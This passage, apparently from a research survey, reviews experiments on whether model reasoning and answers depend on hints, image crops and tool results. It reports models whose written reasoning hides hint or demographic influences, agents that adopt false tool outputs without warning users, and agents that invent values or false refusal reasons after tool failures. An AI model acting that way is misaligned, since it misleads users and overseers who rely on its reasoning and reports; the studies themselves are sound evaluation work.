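Whether a text mentions a hint also depends partly on chance. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the probability that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or in a pattern of marked examples, sampling more texts made little difference to that probability for any of the three. Those hints seem to influence the models in a way that their texts rarely mention.

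Macar and colleagues traced how a hint's influence builds up over a reasoning trace. They found 40 questions on which a hint, a professor's supposed opinion, made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they hand-picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the trace, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible.

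They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Some of the gradual rise would probably appear without a hint, because any argument that concludes option B is correct makes B more likely as more of the argument becomes available. Moving unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answers would show how much of the rise is specific to the hint.

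Similar effects can occur without a planted hint. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same résumés under different names and asked whether to interview the candidate. Its reasoning almost never mentions ethnicity or gender in such tasks. Yet differences in the kinds of sentences it wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between its decisions on Black women and White men. That figure comes from a statistical model of unedited traces, which is weaker evidence than an intervention. The pattern was also statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

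### Whether the text is true of the image

Checking a text's statements against the image tests whether the text is accurate, not whether the model used it. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) divides reasoning into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. A second model then judges whether each perception step is true. On 300 examples, the best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed closely with human annotators about which steps were perception and which were reasoning (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less about which descriptions were true (0.69).

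The accuracy of the descriptions was only weakly related to the accuracy of the final answers. Uppaal and colleagues also had models rewrite their false descriptions, which made the descriptions more accurate, while final accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Many of the false descriptions therefore probably had little influence on the answer, though opposite changes in individual answers may have cancelled out.

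*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 3,000 pairs of pictures in which objects have changed color, moved or disappeared. GLM-4.5V was the best at noticing that two pictures differed, at 92.5%, but scored only 58.3% for how well its reasoning matched the actual differences. Lv and colleagues call this gap "seeing but lying". A simpler explanation is that noticing some difference is much easier than describing up to five of them correctly.

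They also asked the models in separate questions whether two pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones. MiniCPM-V-2.6 contradicted itself on 23.0% of easy pairs and 10.9% of hard ones. A model that misses a small change can consistently call the pictures the same, so the lower rate on hard pairs may not reflect better reasoning.

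Lv and colleagues also found cases where a model attended to the correct region but its text gave the object the wrong attribute. They interpret this as justification after the fact. But a model can attend to a region without using all the information in it. It may have located the object without identifying its color.

Attention within the text is a similarly weak guide to a sentence's causal effect. Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads, the components that compute attention weights, that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly, at 0.22, with its effect on later sentences under resampling. Blocking attention to a sentence is an intervention, but its effects also correlated only weakly with those of resampling, at 0.20. The two methods measure partly different things, since blocking captures direct effects and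 resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

### Replacement text that states the answer

*Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* describes tests of five models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The experimenters gave each model a false caption or a false opening to its reasoning. They report that this training can make models easier to mislead with such text and their reasoning less faithful, even when benchmark scores rise.

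A second model checked whether each answer matched the reasoning before it. In one example, the written conclusion is that a room has one curtain, but the tested model then correctly chooses the option for two, so the written conclusion cannot have produced that answer.

The false captions and openings state the wrong answer outright. For example, when the question is whether a lamp is above a table, the false opening says that the image shows it is not. A model that answers "no" may have reasoned from this sentence or only repeated it. The result therefore shows how easily text can override the image, but not whether the model works through its own reasoning step by step.

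A better edit changes a premise and leaves the model to work out the conclusion, as the television problem does. Suppose the bakery model has written that the shop opens at 9:00 and stays open for nine hours. The experimenter changes "nine hours" to "seven hours", removes any later mention of the closing time, and asks when the shop closes. If the model says 16:00, it has probably calculated the time from the edited text, since 16:00 appears nowhere in it. A second run with only the sentence "it closes at 16:00" tests whether the model adopts an answer it is given. If that sentence changes the answer and the edited premise does not, the model is responding to stated conclusions, and there is no evidence that it reasons from the steps before them.

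## Testing the images that a tool returns

A model that zooms in on images gets its close-ups from a separate program, so an experimenter can replace a close-up without editing anything the model wrote. Liu et al. and Wang et al. used this method to test overlapping sets of models. Both found models that answer just as well with the wrong close-ups, but Wang et al. also found models whose accuracy falls sharply without the right ones.

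### How a model zooms

A model can take in a limited number of vectors from its vision encoder, so software shrinks very large photographs before encoding them, which can make small print illegible. A crop helps because the tool cuts it from the original file, and the encoder then uses many vectors for a small area.

The model learns about the tool from a description in its instructions. In the setup that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, used, a request needs four coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, a label for the object, and the number of the image to crop. One round works like this:

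1. The model writes some reasoning and then a request. For the bakery's door, the coordinates might be 120, 540, 180 and 660, which give the left, top, right and bottom edges.
2. A program converts them to pixels. In a photograph of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels, this box is 360 pixels wide and 480 high. If the program cannot read the request, it returns an error message.
3. The program adds the crop to the end of the conversation, and all the earlier text and images stay in view.
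4. The model reads the whole conversation and either answers or requests another crop, up to a fixed limit.

DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and Mini-o3 all started from the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and their developers then trained them to zoom. Any difference in how they treat crops must therefore come from that training or from how the developers run them. Thyme also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it crops pictures by writing Python code. Qwen3-VL's developers trained it to zoom before releasing it.

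### Shifted crops and planted errors

Liu and colleagues tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner on V\* and on HR-Bench, a set of questions about very large photographs. They included only answers where the model had zoomed in. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they planted an error in the text or moved the crops.

| Model and change | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
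| DeepEyes, error in text | −13.1 | −13.3 | −9.0 |
| DeepEyes, crops moved | −1.1 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, error in text | −8.2 | −4.5 | −3.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, crops moved | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

All six text effects are statistically significant, and none of the crop effects are. The p-value for DeepEyes on V\* implies that moving the crops turned four answers from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, out of 191. The 90% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −3.2 to +1.1 points, so moving the crops could still lower accuracy on V\* by about three points. HR-Bench gives a narrower interval, but its 800 items are 200 questions with the options in four different orders, so they provide less independent evidence than 800 separate questions would.

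Liu and colleagues planted strong errors by telling GPT-4o to replace the correct detail with one of the wrong answer options at every mention. With the photograph in view, DeepEyes still answered 75.9% of the V\* questions correctly despite its own false text, compared with 89.0% before the edit. Both the text and the crops have little effect compared with what the model can get from the photograph, so it would be wrong to conclude that the text determines the answer and the crops do nothing.

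Liu and colleagues describe their experiment as a diagnostic probe "rather than strict causal identification". One reason for caution is that, by their definition, the text stays fixed while the crop changes. If the model wrote some of that text after seeing the real crop, the crop's content may still reach the answer through the text.

GPT-4o also rated the crops. A crop was relevant if it supported the model's answer, and the crops were sufficient if GPT-4o could answer the question from them alone.

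| Rating | Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | DeepEyes | 50.0% | 38.1% | 24.5% |
| Relevant | Pixel-Reasoner | 26.2% | 32.4% | 21.9% |
| Sufficient | DeepEyes | 59.4% | 44.1% | 25.8% |
| Sufficient | Pixel-Reasoner | 41.0% | 41.6% | 34.0% |

Human annotators agreed with about 90% of GPT-4o's ratings on V\*, but they were more generous to Pixel-Reasoner, judging 37.2% of its cases relevant.

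The averages combine very different results for different types of question. DeepEyes's crops were sufficient for 85.4% of questions about a single object's attributes, such as its colour, but for only 19.4% of questions about the relative positions of two objects. Its crops cover less than 1% of the photograph on average, so they seldom contain both objects.

This difference helps explain why moving the crops had little effect. On the relation questions, most crops contained little useful evidence to lose. On the attribute questions, they usually contained enough evidence, yet moving them lowered accuracy by a net of one question in 115. Bad crops cannot explain that result, so either DeepEyes had already identified the attribute from the full photograph, or it did not use what the crop showed.

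The test can detect reliance on crops in a similar model. Liu and colleagues retrained a model to request crops that are sufficient by themselves, and moving those crops lowered its V\* accuracy by a statistically significant 3.7 points.

### Wrong crops throughout a run

Wang and colleagues had the model write all its later text from the wrong pictures, so that it could not draw on old remarks about the right ones. They tested six models on five benchmarks, including VisualProbe, which has open-ended questions about small targets among many distractors, and MME-RealWorld-Lite, which has 1,919 multiple-choice questions. The ranges below are in percentage points and cover all five benchmarks. The zoom counts are for V\*.

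| Model | Gain from having tools | Effect of wrong crops | Zooms per question, real crops | Zooms per question, wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.4 to 0.0 | −1.6 to +1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Thyme | +2.6 to +6.3 | −1.0 to +1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −0.4 to +10.0 | −15.1 to −2.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −1.6 to +6.8 | −48.2 to −14.7 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −3.7 to +11.7 | −60.7 to −21.3 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
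| Mini-o3 | +4.8 to +21.3 | −64.2 to −50.4 | 2.1 | 9.1 |

As in the earlier audit, DeepEyes's accuracy hardly depends on what the crops show, even on HR-Bench 8K, where shrinking the photograph should matter most.

Pixel-Reasoner's result depends on the benchmark. On V\* it lost only 2.1 points, close to the 1.6 that Liu and colleagues measured. On MME-RealWorld-Lite it fell from 64.4% to 49.3%, below the 54.4% it scored without tools. The claim that Pixel-Reasoner ignores its crops therefore holds for V\* at most.

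On V\*, Thyme made about one request for every ten questions, so there was almost nothing to replace, and its small effects do not show that it ignores crops. It still scored 3.0 points higher with tools than without, a gain that crops can hardly account for. Wang and colleagues switched the tools off by changing the instructions, so the comparison also includes any effect of that change.

### Why Mini-o3 loses 64 points and DeepEyes loses none

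The two models respond differently to a bad crop. When Wang and colleagues asked DeepEyes what a glove in a photograph was made of, it wrote that rubber was a likely material and that it would zoom in to confirm. It then received random noise instead of the crop, wrote that the glove was "indeed" made of a flexible material resembling rubber, and answered "rubber". DeepEyes never began a second round of zooming in any of the 191 V\* runs. Mini-o3 kept requesting new crops, usually until it reached the call limit.

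The V\* runs in which Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit show how much of the loss came from running out of calls. Together with the scores without tools, these results divide each model's loss into three parts, in percentage points:

| Part of the loss | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the score with real crops to the score without tools | 5.5 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
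| From the score without tools to the score with wrong crops and a forced answer | 45.7 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| From the forced-answer score to the score when unanswered runs count as wrong | 13.0 | 42.6 | 31.4 |
| Total | 64.2 | 60.7 | 48.2 |

Running out of calls explains about a fifth of Mini-o3's loss, but 70% of the loss for Qwen3-VL-8B and 65% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rest is at least partly due to missing useful visual evidence.

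Losing the evidence in the crops probably explains only a small part of the drop. With real crops, Mini-o3 scored only 5.5 points more than it did without tools. If its score without tools reflects what it can see in the photograph, losing the crops should lower the score by about that much. The other 45.7 points must come from harm done by the wrong crops. They may have led the model to conclude that the object was absent, or a long series of failed searches may have disrupted its reasoning. Having to answer at the limit is also unfamiliar to Mini-o3, which reached the limit in only 20 of 1,528 runs with real crops and got all 20 wrong.

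### Visual Evidence Gain

Replacing a single crop avoids these long searches. If $g$ is the correct option's lead, and $g_{\text{irrelevant}}$ is its average after three crops from elsewhere in the photograph, Visual Evidence Gain is

$$\text{VEG} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{irrelevant}} - g_{\text{before}}) = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

Suppose the lead is 0.20 before the zoom, 0.70 after the real crop and 0.55 after an irrelevant one. The real crop raised the lead by 0.50 and the irrelevant crop by 0.35, so the Visual Evidence Gain is 0.15. Comparing only the lead before and after the zoom would have attributed the full 0.50 to the crop.

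DeepEyes shows the same pattern more strongly. Its average rise was 0.412 with real crops and 0.359 with irrelevant ones, so about 87% of the rise did not depend on the crop showing the right place.

A positive average can include crops that do harm. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the mean Visual Evidence Gain was +0.28 in runs that ended correctly and −0.20 in runs that ended wrongly, so the crops in the failed runs, on average, moved the model away from the right answer. In Mini-o3, the gain fell from 0.104 for the first zoom to 0.011 for the fourth and later zooms.

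For questions without answer options, Wang and colleagues replaced the lead with the average log probability of the words in the correct answer. On VisualProbe, crops again had little effect in DeepEyes, while in Qwen3-VL-8B they tended to help in successful runs and hurt in failed ones. However, the values varied too widely to compare the sizes of the effects.

### What an irrelevant crop may contribute

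Visual Evidence Gain assumes that its baseline, the irrelevant crop, contains no evidence. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to check this assumption. The researchers wrote 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes, and in 99% of them the target covers at most 1% of the picture. They supplied the cropping tool themselves, so they could replace its output even for closed models.

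| Condition | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Black crops | 8.3% | 12.0% |
| Random crops from the same picture | 23.7% | 25.7% |
| Real crops | 31.2% | 56.0% |

Random crops raised both models' accuracy by about nine points over having no tool, probably because a random crop still shows part of the scene in full detail, and one of several may contain the target. GPT-5.4 made 11 requests per question when it received real crops, so it probably also had many chances to find the target with random ones. For that model, random crops gave more than half of the benefit of real ones. The estimated contribution of the crops is 7.6 points when measured against random crops and 22.9 points against black ones.

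Lucky hits are unlikely to explain DeepEyes's rise of 0.359 on V\*, because it usually made one request and its crops were so small that a random one would seldom include the target. The timing of the reading may matter more. DeepEyes zooms before it answers in about four runs out of five, so a marker that makes it answer before the zoom interrupts its usual routine. After any picture arrives, it is at the point where it normally answers, which may sharpen its preference. The text of the request may also help by naming the object and its position. A further reading after a black picture would show how much of the rise depends on visual content, though a black picture has its own problems.

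Visual Evidence Gain compares a real crop with an irrelevant one rather than with no evidence, so it can be wrong in either direction. It is too low if the irrelevant crops contain some evidence, and it can be too high if they mislead the model and lower $g_{\text{irrelevant}}$.

### Sorting the runs into four groups

Wang and colleagues then used these measurements to classify whole runs, with the following rules applied in order:

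1. If the model never zoomed, the run is "No-call".
2. If the lead was already above 0.95 before the first zoom, or no crop had a Visual Evidence Gain of at least 0.01, the run is "Calling Without Looking".
3. If the model kept zooming after its lead had passed 0.95, or reached the call limit, the run is "Looking Without Planning".
4. Any other run is "Calibrated", meaning that the model used the tool well.

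The table gives each group's share of the V\* runs, then the gain from having tools and how much of that gain came from Calibrated runs, both in percentage points.

| Model | No-call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated | Gain from tools | Part from Calibrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 | +3.5 |
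| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 | +3.3 |

In the three models that gained from tools, most of the gain came from Calibrated runs. The pattern was similar on HR-Bench 4K, where Calibrated runs contributed 3.4 of Mini-o3's 4.8 points and 4.4 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 5.0. The result also held under most changes to the two thresholds. But when Wang and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.80, Calibrated runs contributed less than half of Mini-o3's gain on V\*, or 2.0 points.

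The name "Calling Without Looking" is misleading for many of the runs in that group. A run in which the model was already confident of the right answer enters the group by rule, whatever the model did with the crop. The counts that Wang and colleagues report for first zooms show how often this happened:

| Model | Runs in the group | Already confident before the first zoom | In the group for the crops' effect |
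|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 139 | 56 | 83 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 135 | 125 | 10 |
| Mini-o3 | 66 | 39 | 27 |

Nearly all of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs in this group are there because the model was already confident. It didn't need the zooms in those runs to answer correctly, but it may still have used the images.

The rule about the crops' effect has its own flaw, because it counts only crops that help. A crop that strongly favours a wrong answer has a negative Visual Evidence Gain, so a run with only that crop also counts as "without looking", even though the crop changed the model's preference. In DeepEyes, the crop had almost no effect in 72 of the 83 runs and did harm in the other 11. The crop therefore had room to help but made almost no difference in 72 of the 154 runs where DeepEyes zoomed, or just under half.

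Qwen3-VL-8B's behaviour with wrong crops also conflicts with the label "Calling Without Looking". It reached the call limit in 59.2% of those runs, which it could do only by reacting to what the crops showed. Even if all the runs outside the label, 29.3% of the total, had reached the limit, about another 30% must have come from questions where the model supposedly did not look. The two figures come from separate runs, but the difference is too large for random variation to explain. For these questions, the crop had little effect on which option the model preferred but a large effect on whether it kept searching.

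The text the models wrote is better evidence for the label. In about 58% of the "Calling Without Looking" runs, the model had already written its final answer before it zoomed, compared with 28% of Calibrated runs. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards only the final answer, but they did not test this.

### Gains from the tool and gains in the model

A model that scores higher after learning to zoom may have become better at zooming, or simply better at reading the original photograph. Ma and colleagues separated these by testing models repeatedly during training, each time with and without the tool. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on about 15,000 questions and tested them on six benchmarks. At any point in training,

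$$\text{change in accuracy with the tool} = \text{change without the tool} + \text{change in the tool's advantage}$$

where the tool's advantage is accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it. Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over the whole of training. The change in the tool's advantage made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL, and the rest was change that also appeared without the tool.

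The 22% calculation ignores whether a change is positive or negative, so the figure is not a share of the improvement. The zoom tool gave Qwen3-VL a large advantage at the start of training. Although the training was meant to teach the model to zoom, that advantage shrank as the model got better at answering without the tool.

Ma and colleagues also split the tool's advantage into gains and harms. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. With the tool available, it corrects 8 of its 40 errors after zooming and 2 without zooming, but loses 5 of its 60 correct answers after zooming and 1 without zooming. The advantage is 8 + 2 − 5 − 1 = 4 points. In the real experiments, the models mainly learned to reduce the harms, which fell steadily during training. The corrections made after zooming rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, and declined in Qwen3-VL.

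Some of the harm came from the tool's description alone. When Ma and colleagues showed the description but did not let the model use the tool, average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 40.0% in Qwen3-VL. This is a presence effect that involves no picture. In a comparison of tools against no tools, like the one Wang and colleagues made, harm from the instructions can therefore mask a benefit from the crops.

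Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool to check whether the models' improvement on tool-free tests depended on practice with it. Tested without tools, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. The models' better reading of the full photograph evidently did not come from learning to zoom.

*Diversity Over Frequency* reports a contrasting result. Its models also used tools less as training went on while their accuracy rose, but removing the tools entirely made performance worse. The paper suggests that tools act as scaffolding during training. The two results may differ because of the tasks or the training method, and they leave open whether a crop can help a model during training even if the model no longer needs it afterwards.

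*Position*, a paper from the same 2026 conference, goes further and argues that images inside the reasoning play no significant role in the success of recent zooming models. It attributes most of the gain to better text generation. Zhao and colleagues cite three studies for a similar conclusion. Ma and colleagues' own examples show that this claim would be too strong if applied to every model. They collected 269 cases in which a zoom had corrected an error. Two people and an AI judge then checked whether the crop had helped in a way that made sense to a person. The crop had done so in 93.0% of Qwen3-VL's cases and 63.4% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

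They also inspected questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed both before and after training. In 99 of these failures the model had zoomed:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The crop showed the wrong place | 52 |
| The crop held enough evidence, but the answer was wrong | 37 |
| The crop showed the right place, but the detail was still hard to see | 10 |

In those 37 cases, the model had not found the answer in the photograph and the crop contained the answer, so redundancy cannot explain the failure. These cases are the clearest evidence in these audits of a model failing to use what a crop shows. Another 271 failures involved no zoom. Ma and colleagues labelled 100 of them and judged that the model should have zoomed in on the photograph in 82.

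### Closed models

The VisualNeedle results show that some closed models use what a crop contains. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 30 points higher with real crops than with random ones, and GPT-5.4's was 7.6 points higher. Two open models gained less from the tool on the same questions. Kimi K2.5 improved from 10.8% to 19.3%, and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking from 8.3% to 11.4%. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found a similar division when it supplied models with zoomed views. The views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but on average they made little difference to open models or lowered their accuracy.

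These results do not show how often closed models depend on crops in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues chose questions that a model could not answer from the whole picture, so a model had to use its crops to succeed. On an easier photograph, the same model might zoom in and then give an answer it already had. Chen and colleagues also ran the replacement tests only once for each model.

Outside researchers can repeat such tests on any closed model that accepts a custom tool, but the model may treat that tool differently from a built-in zoom tool. They cannot audit the built-in tools of models such as o3 and o4-mini, so they cannot tell what share of these models' own zooms affects their answers.

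## Testing search results, code output and other textual tool results

A crop comes from a photograph the model can still see, but a search result or a program's output usually adds new information to the context. The main bypass is then the model's own knowledge or ability. If it learned the fact in training or can do the calculation without the program, it gives the same answer with or without the tool.

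### Three ways to change a result

An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop until it can answer. Suppose one searches the web for the bakery's closing time and finds a page that gives 18:00. An experimenter can change 18:00 to 16:00 in the returned text, replace it with an error or an empty page, or edit the website behind the search tool so that the agent finds 16:00 through its own queries. Editing the website takes more work, but it stops the agent from recovering the old time with a second search.

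| Response when 18:00 becomes 16:00 | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent answers 16:00 | The answer depends on the result | Whether the agent had good reason to doubt it |
| The agent answers 18:00 without comment | This change did not alter the answer | Whether the agent relied on memory or another page, or never read the changed text |
| The agent reports that its sources disagree | The agent read the result and compared it with something | Whether it would use a result that it did not doubt |

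After an error or an empty page, the agent should report that it could not find the closing time. If it gives an exact time anyway, it recalled the time from memory, got it from another source or made it up.

### Plausible false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results that 14 models received from three tools. For web search, they rewrote the retrieved text to support a wrong answer to each of 418 factual questions. For example, when the question asked for the chancellor of Germany, the wrong answer was a former chancellor (plausible), a made-up name (invented) or the number 11 (unrelated). Agents gave the wrong answer 68.0% of the time when it was plausible, 36.9% when it was invented and 12.6% when it was unrelated. When the changes were plausible, the agents also adopted 40.1% of false claims in a second model's summaries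 and 35.5% of altered numbers from an arithmetic program.

These adoption rates include questions that the model could not have answered alone, where trusting the tool is reasonable. Yang and colleagues therefore recalculated the rates for questions that the model usually answered correctly without tools, and found 56.4% for search, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for arithmetic. Believing a search result can still be sensible on these questions, because the model's knowledge may be out of date, but that reason doesn't apply to arithmetic. GPT-OSS-120B solved 89.3% of the arithmetic problems by itself, yet it gave the altered number on 59.2% of those it could solve.

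The way a false result reaches the model can also matter. Across six models, agents adopted 40.2% of altered numbers that came from the program, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. For search results, the two rates were nearly equal. The comparison changed which tools the agent had, so the change of source may not fully explain the difference. Still, an experimenter who pastes fake program output into the prompt may badly underestimate how much the agent relies on output from the real program.

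Many agents noticed the conflict and adopted the false result anyway. In the arithmetic runs that ended with the altered number, 88% and 96% of the reasoning traces from two Qwen models expressed doubt about the result, and 73% and 64% contained the correct value. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false search result or number included a warning to the user. An experimenter who records only final answers would therefore miss most of these conflicts.

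### Forced answers before and after a call

An experimenter can also leave the tool results unchanged and force the agent to answer before and after each call. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for 15,782 calls by an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B. The agent had six tools for examining images, including a text reader and an object detector. The forced answer went from wrong to right in 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong in 9.9%. Its correctness did not change in the other 78.3%.

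As usual, this readout misses effects that come through later reasoning. The experiment also didn't include an irrelevant result for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of a result's content from the effect of its presence. But a further experiment suggests that the agents could do without most calls. The researchers trained a small program to decide, before each call, whether to run it or skip it. With a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, this reduced the average from 1.34 calls per question to 0.20, while accuracy went from 75.2% to 75.3%.

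They also looked for cases where a wrong tool result overturned a correct answer, and found 43 among 309, or 13.9%. This figure is less certain because another model judged which results were wrong, and two rounds of its judgments disagreed on 35% of the sampled calls. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate for correct results. If the agent was right before about 70% of all its calls, the 9.9% of calls that did harm were 14% of those that could have. On that assumption, wrong results were no more harmful than tool results in general.

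A controlled swap gives much clearer evidence of misplaced trust. Liu, Song and colleagues added a detector's text report to pictures that definitely contained a given object. The model gave a 99.3% probability that the object was visible with a report that it was present, but only 14.2% with a report that it was absent, although the picture was in view throughout. Instructing the model to distrust reports that contradicted the picture raised the lower figure only to 46.1%.

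### Results that are missing or unusable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a tool returns nothing usable. It used invented private records, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, so the model could not know the answer. Every call and retry failed. A response counted as dishonest if it presented a value that the result could not support, or gave a false reason for refusing, such as an invented company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 14.1% of 688 cases, but the rate depended heavily on how the tool failed.

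| What the tool returned | Status shown to the agent | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Text cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| The wrong fields | OK | 14.0% |
| Outdated information | OK | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters | OK | 23.3% |
| A marker reading "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3% |

The agent reported the failure when the tool signalled it, but often didn't notice the problem when the status was OK.

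The label "fabrication" covers both inventing a value and copying text that the tool returned in place of one. An invented balance of $4,182.30 cannot have come from the tool, whereas an agent that reports a balance of "#Zx!!" has copied the tool's content too faithfully. These behaviours are opposites in a causal test, but both count towards the same rate. Copying seems especially likely when a marker or unreadable text replaces the value, so the high rates for those failures are weak evidence that agents make up data.

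One added instruction, to write a line before answering that stated whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the experiment did not test whether the instruction also makes agents reject good results.

### Where a result gets lost

An unchanged answer may mean that the agent never saw the changed result. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, avoided this uncertainty by following each result through three stages. Their agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions with PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. The program always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could re-run all 11,007 of the agents' simulations and ask:

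- *Build*: did any of the agent's simulations produce the correct value?
- *Exposure*: if so, did that value appear in text the agent received?
- *Closure*: if so, did the agent answer with it?

They either pasted the simulator's report into the context or saved it as a file, with a table of contents that the agent could use to open sections. The stage figures cover the 137 questions with numeric answers.

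| Model and delivery | Build | Exposure | Closure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, report pasted | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1, report in a file | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.2, report pasted | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2, report in a file | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 58.0% |

The agents computed the correct value about as often either way, but answered with it less often when the report was in a file. GPT-5.2 did not open that file in 60% of runs. It usually read a second file that it had told the simulator to write, which gave the same values with more digits. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the last digits and chose 2.750, one of the wrong options.

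To rule out differences in the simulations, the researchers stopped 131 GPT-5.2 runs after the first successful simulation and continued each one twice, once with the report pasted in and once with it in a file. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the file. An instruction that named the report as the authoritative source raised closure to 98.8%, whereas an instruction to round correctly left it at 81.5%. The choice of file therefore caused the loss at this stage. The loss matters less in practice than it does on these questions, whose answer options often differed only in the last digit.

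These agents used the simulation but did not open the report. The two files are redundant, so changing a number in the report alone would have no effect, whereas changing the simulation would change both files.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) changed data at the source by adding or removing surgery in cancer patients' records, then let six agents read the records one section at a time and recommend treatment. An agent scored 1 if its recommendations changed as expected, 0.5 if it acknowledged the change without acting on it, and 0 otherwise. Over about 100 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.27 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.05. All six agents opened the section on procedures about equally often, so Turk suggests that GPT-5.4 retrieves the information but does not respond to it.

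The low scores have other possible explanations. The tool returned at most 8 kilobytes per section, and half the records were longer than about 80,000 characters, so the changed entry may sometimes have been cut off. Deleting an operation left other notes that still called the patient "post-op", and an agent that trusted those notes scored 0. Medical annotators found 29 of 49 surgery changes incoherent, such as an operation meant to cure a patient whose cancer had already spread. The automatic judge agreed with them only slightly better than chance on individual surgery cases. These problems make the scores a poor estimate of how often agents ignore a record, but they are a weaker explanation for the gap between models on the same cases.

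The scoring method can detect a response. When Turk put the whole record in the prompt and added that an earlier treatment had failed, the six models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.87. A repeat of the agent test should log whether the changed sentence appeared in a tool result, as the simulator study did.

### Ignoring a tool and trusting it too much

Researchers disagree about how a model should respond to a surprising result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks in which the tool's value contradicted the one they had probably memorised, and counted a response as successful if it used the tool's value. Seventeen of the models called the tool and then ignored its result in at most 5.5% of tasks. The rate was 11.2% for Llama-3.1-70B and 30.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B failed more often by not calling the tool at all.

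Yang and colleagues would count much of this success as failure. GPT-5.4-mini ignored the tool's result in only 5.5% of Soni's tasks, and it adopted 72.0% of the plausible false search results in Yang and colleagues' tests. The same tendency to accept tool results could produce both figures.

A large content effect therefore shows that an agent depends on its tool, but not that the tool helps it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the agent's prompt and tools the same and varied whether the tools returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or none. The scores below measure word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages.

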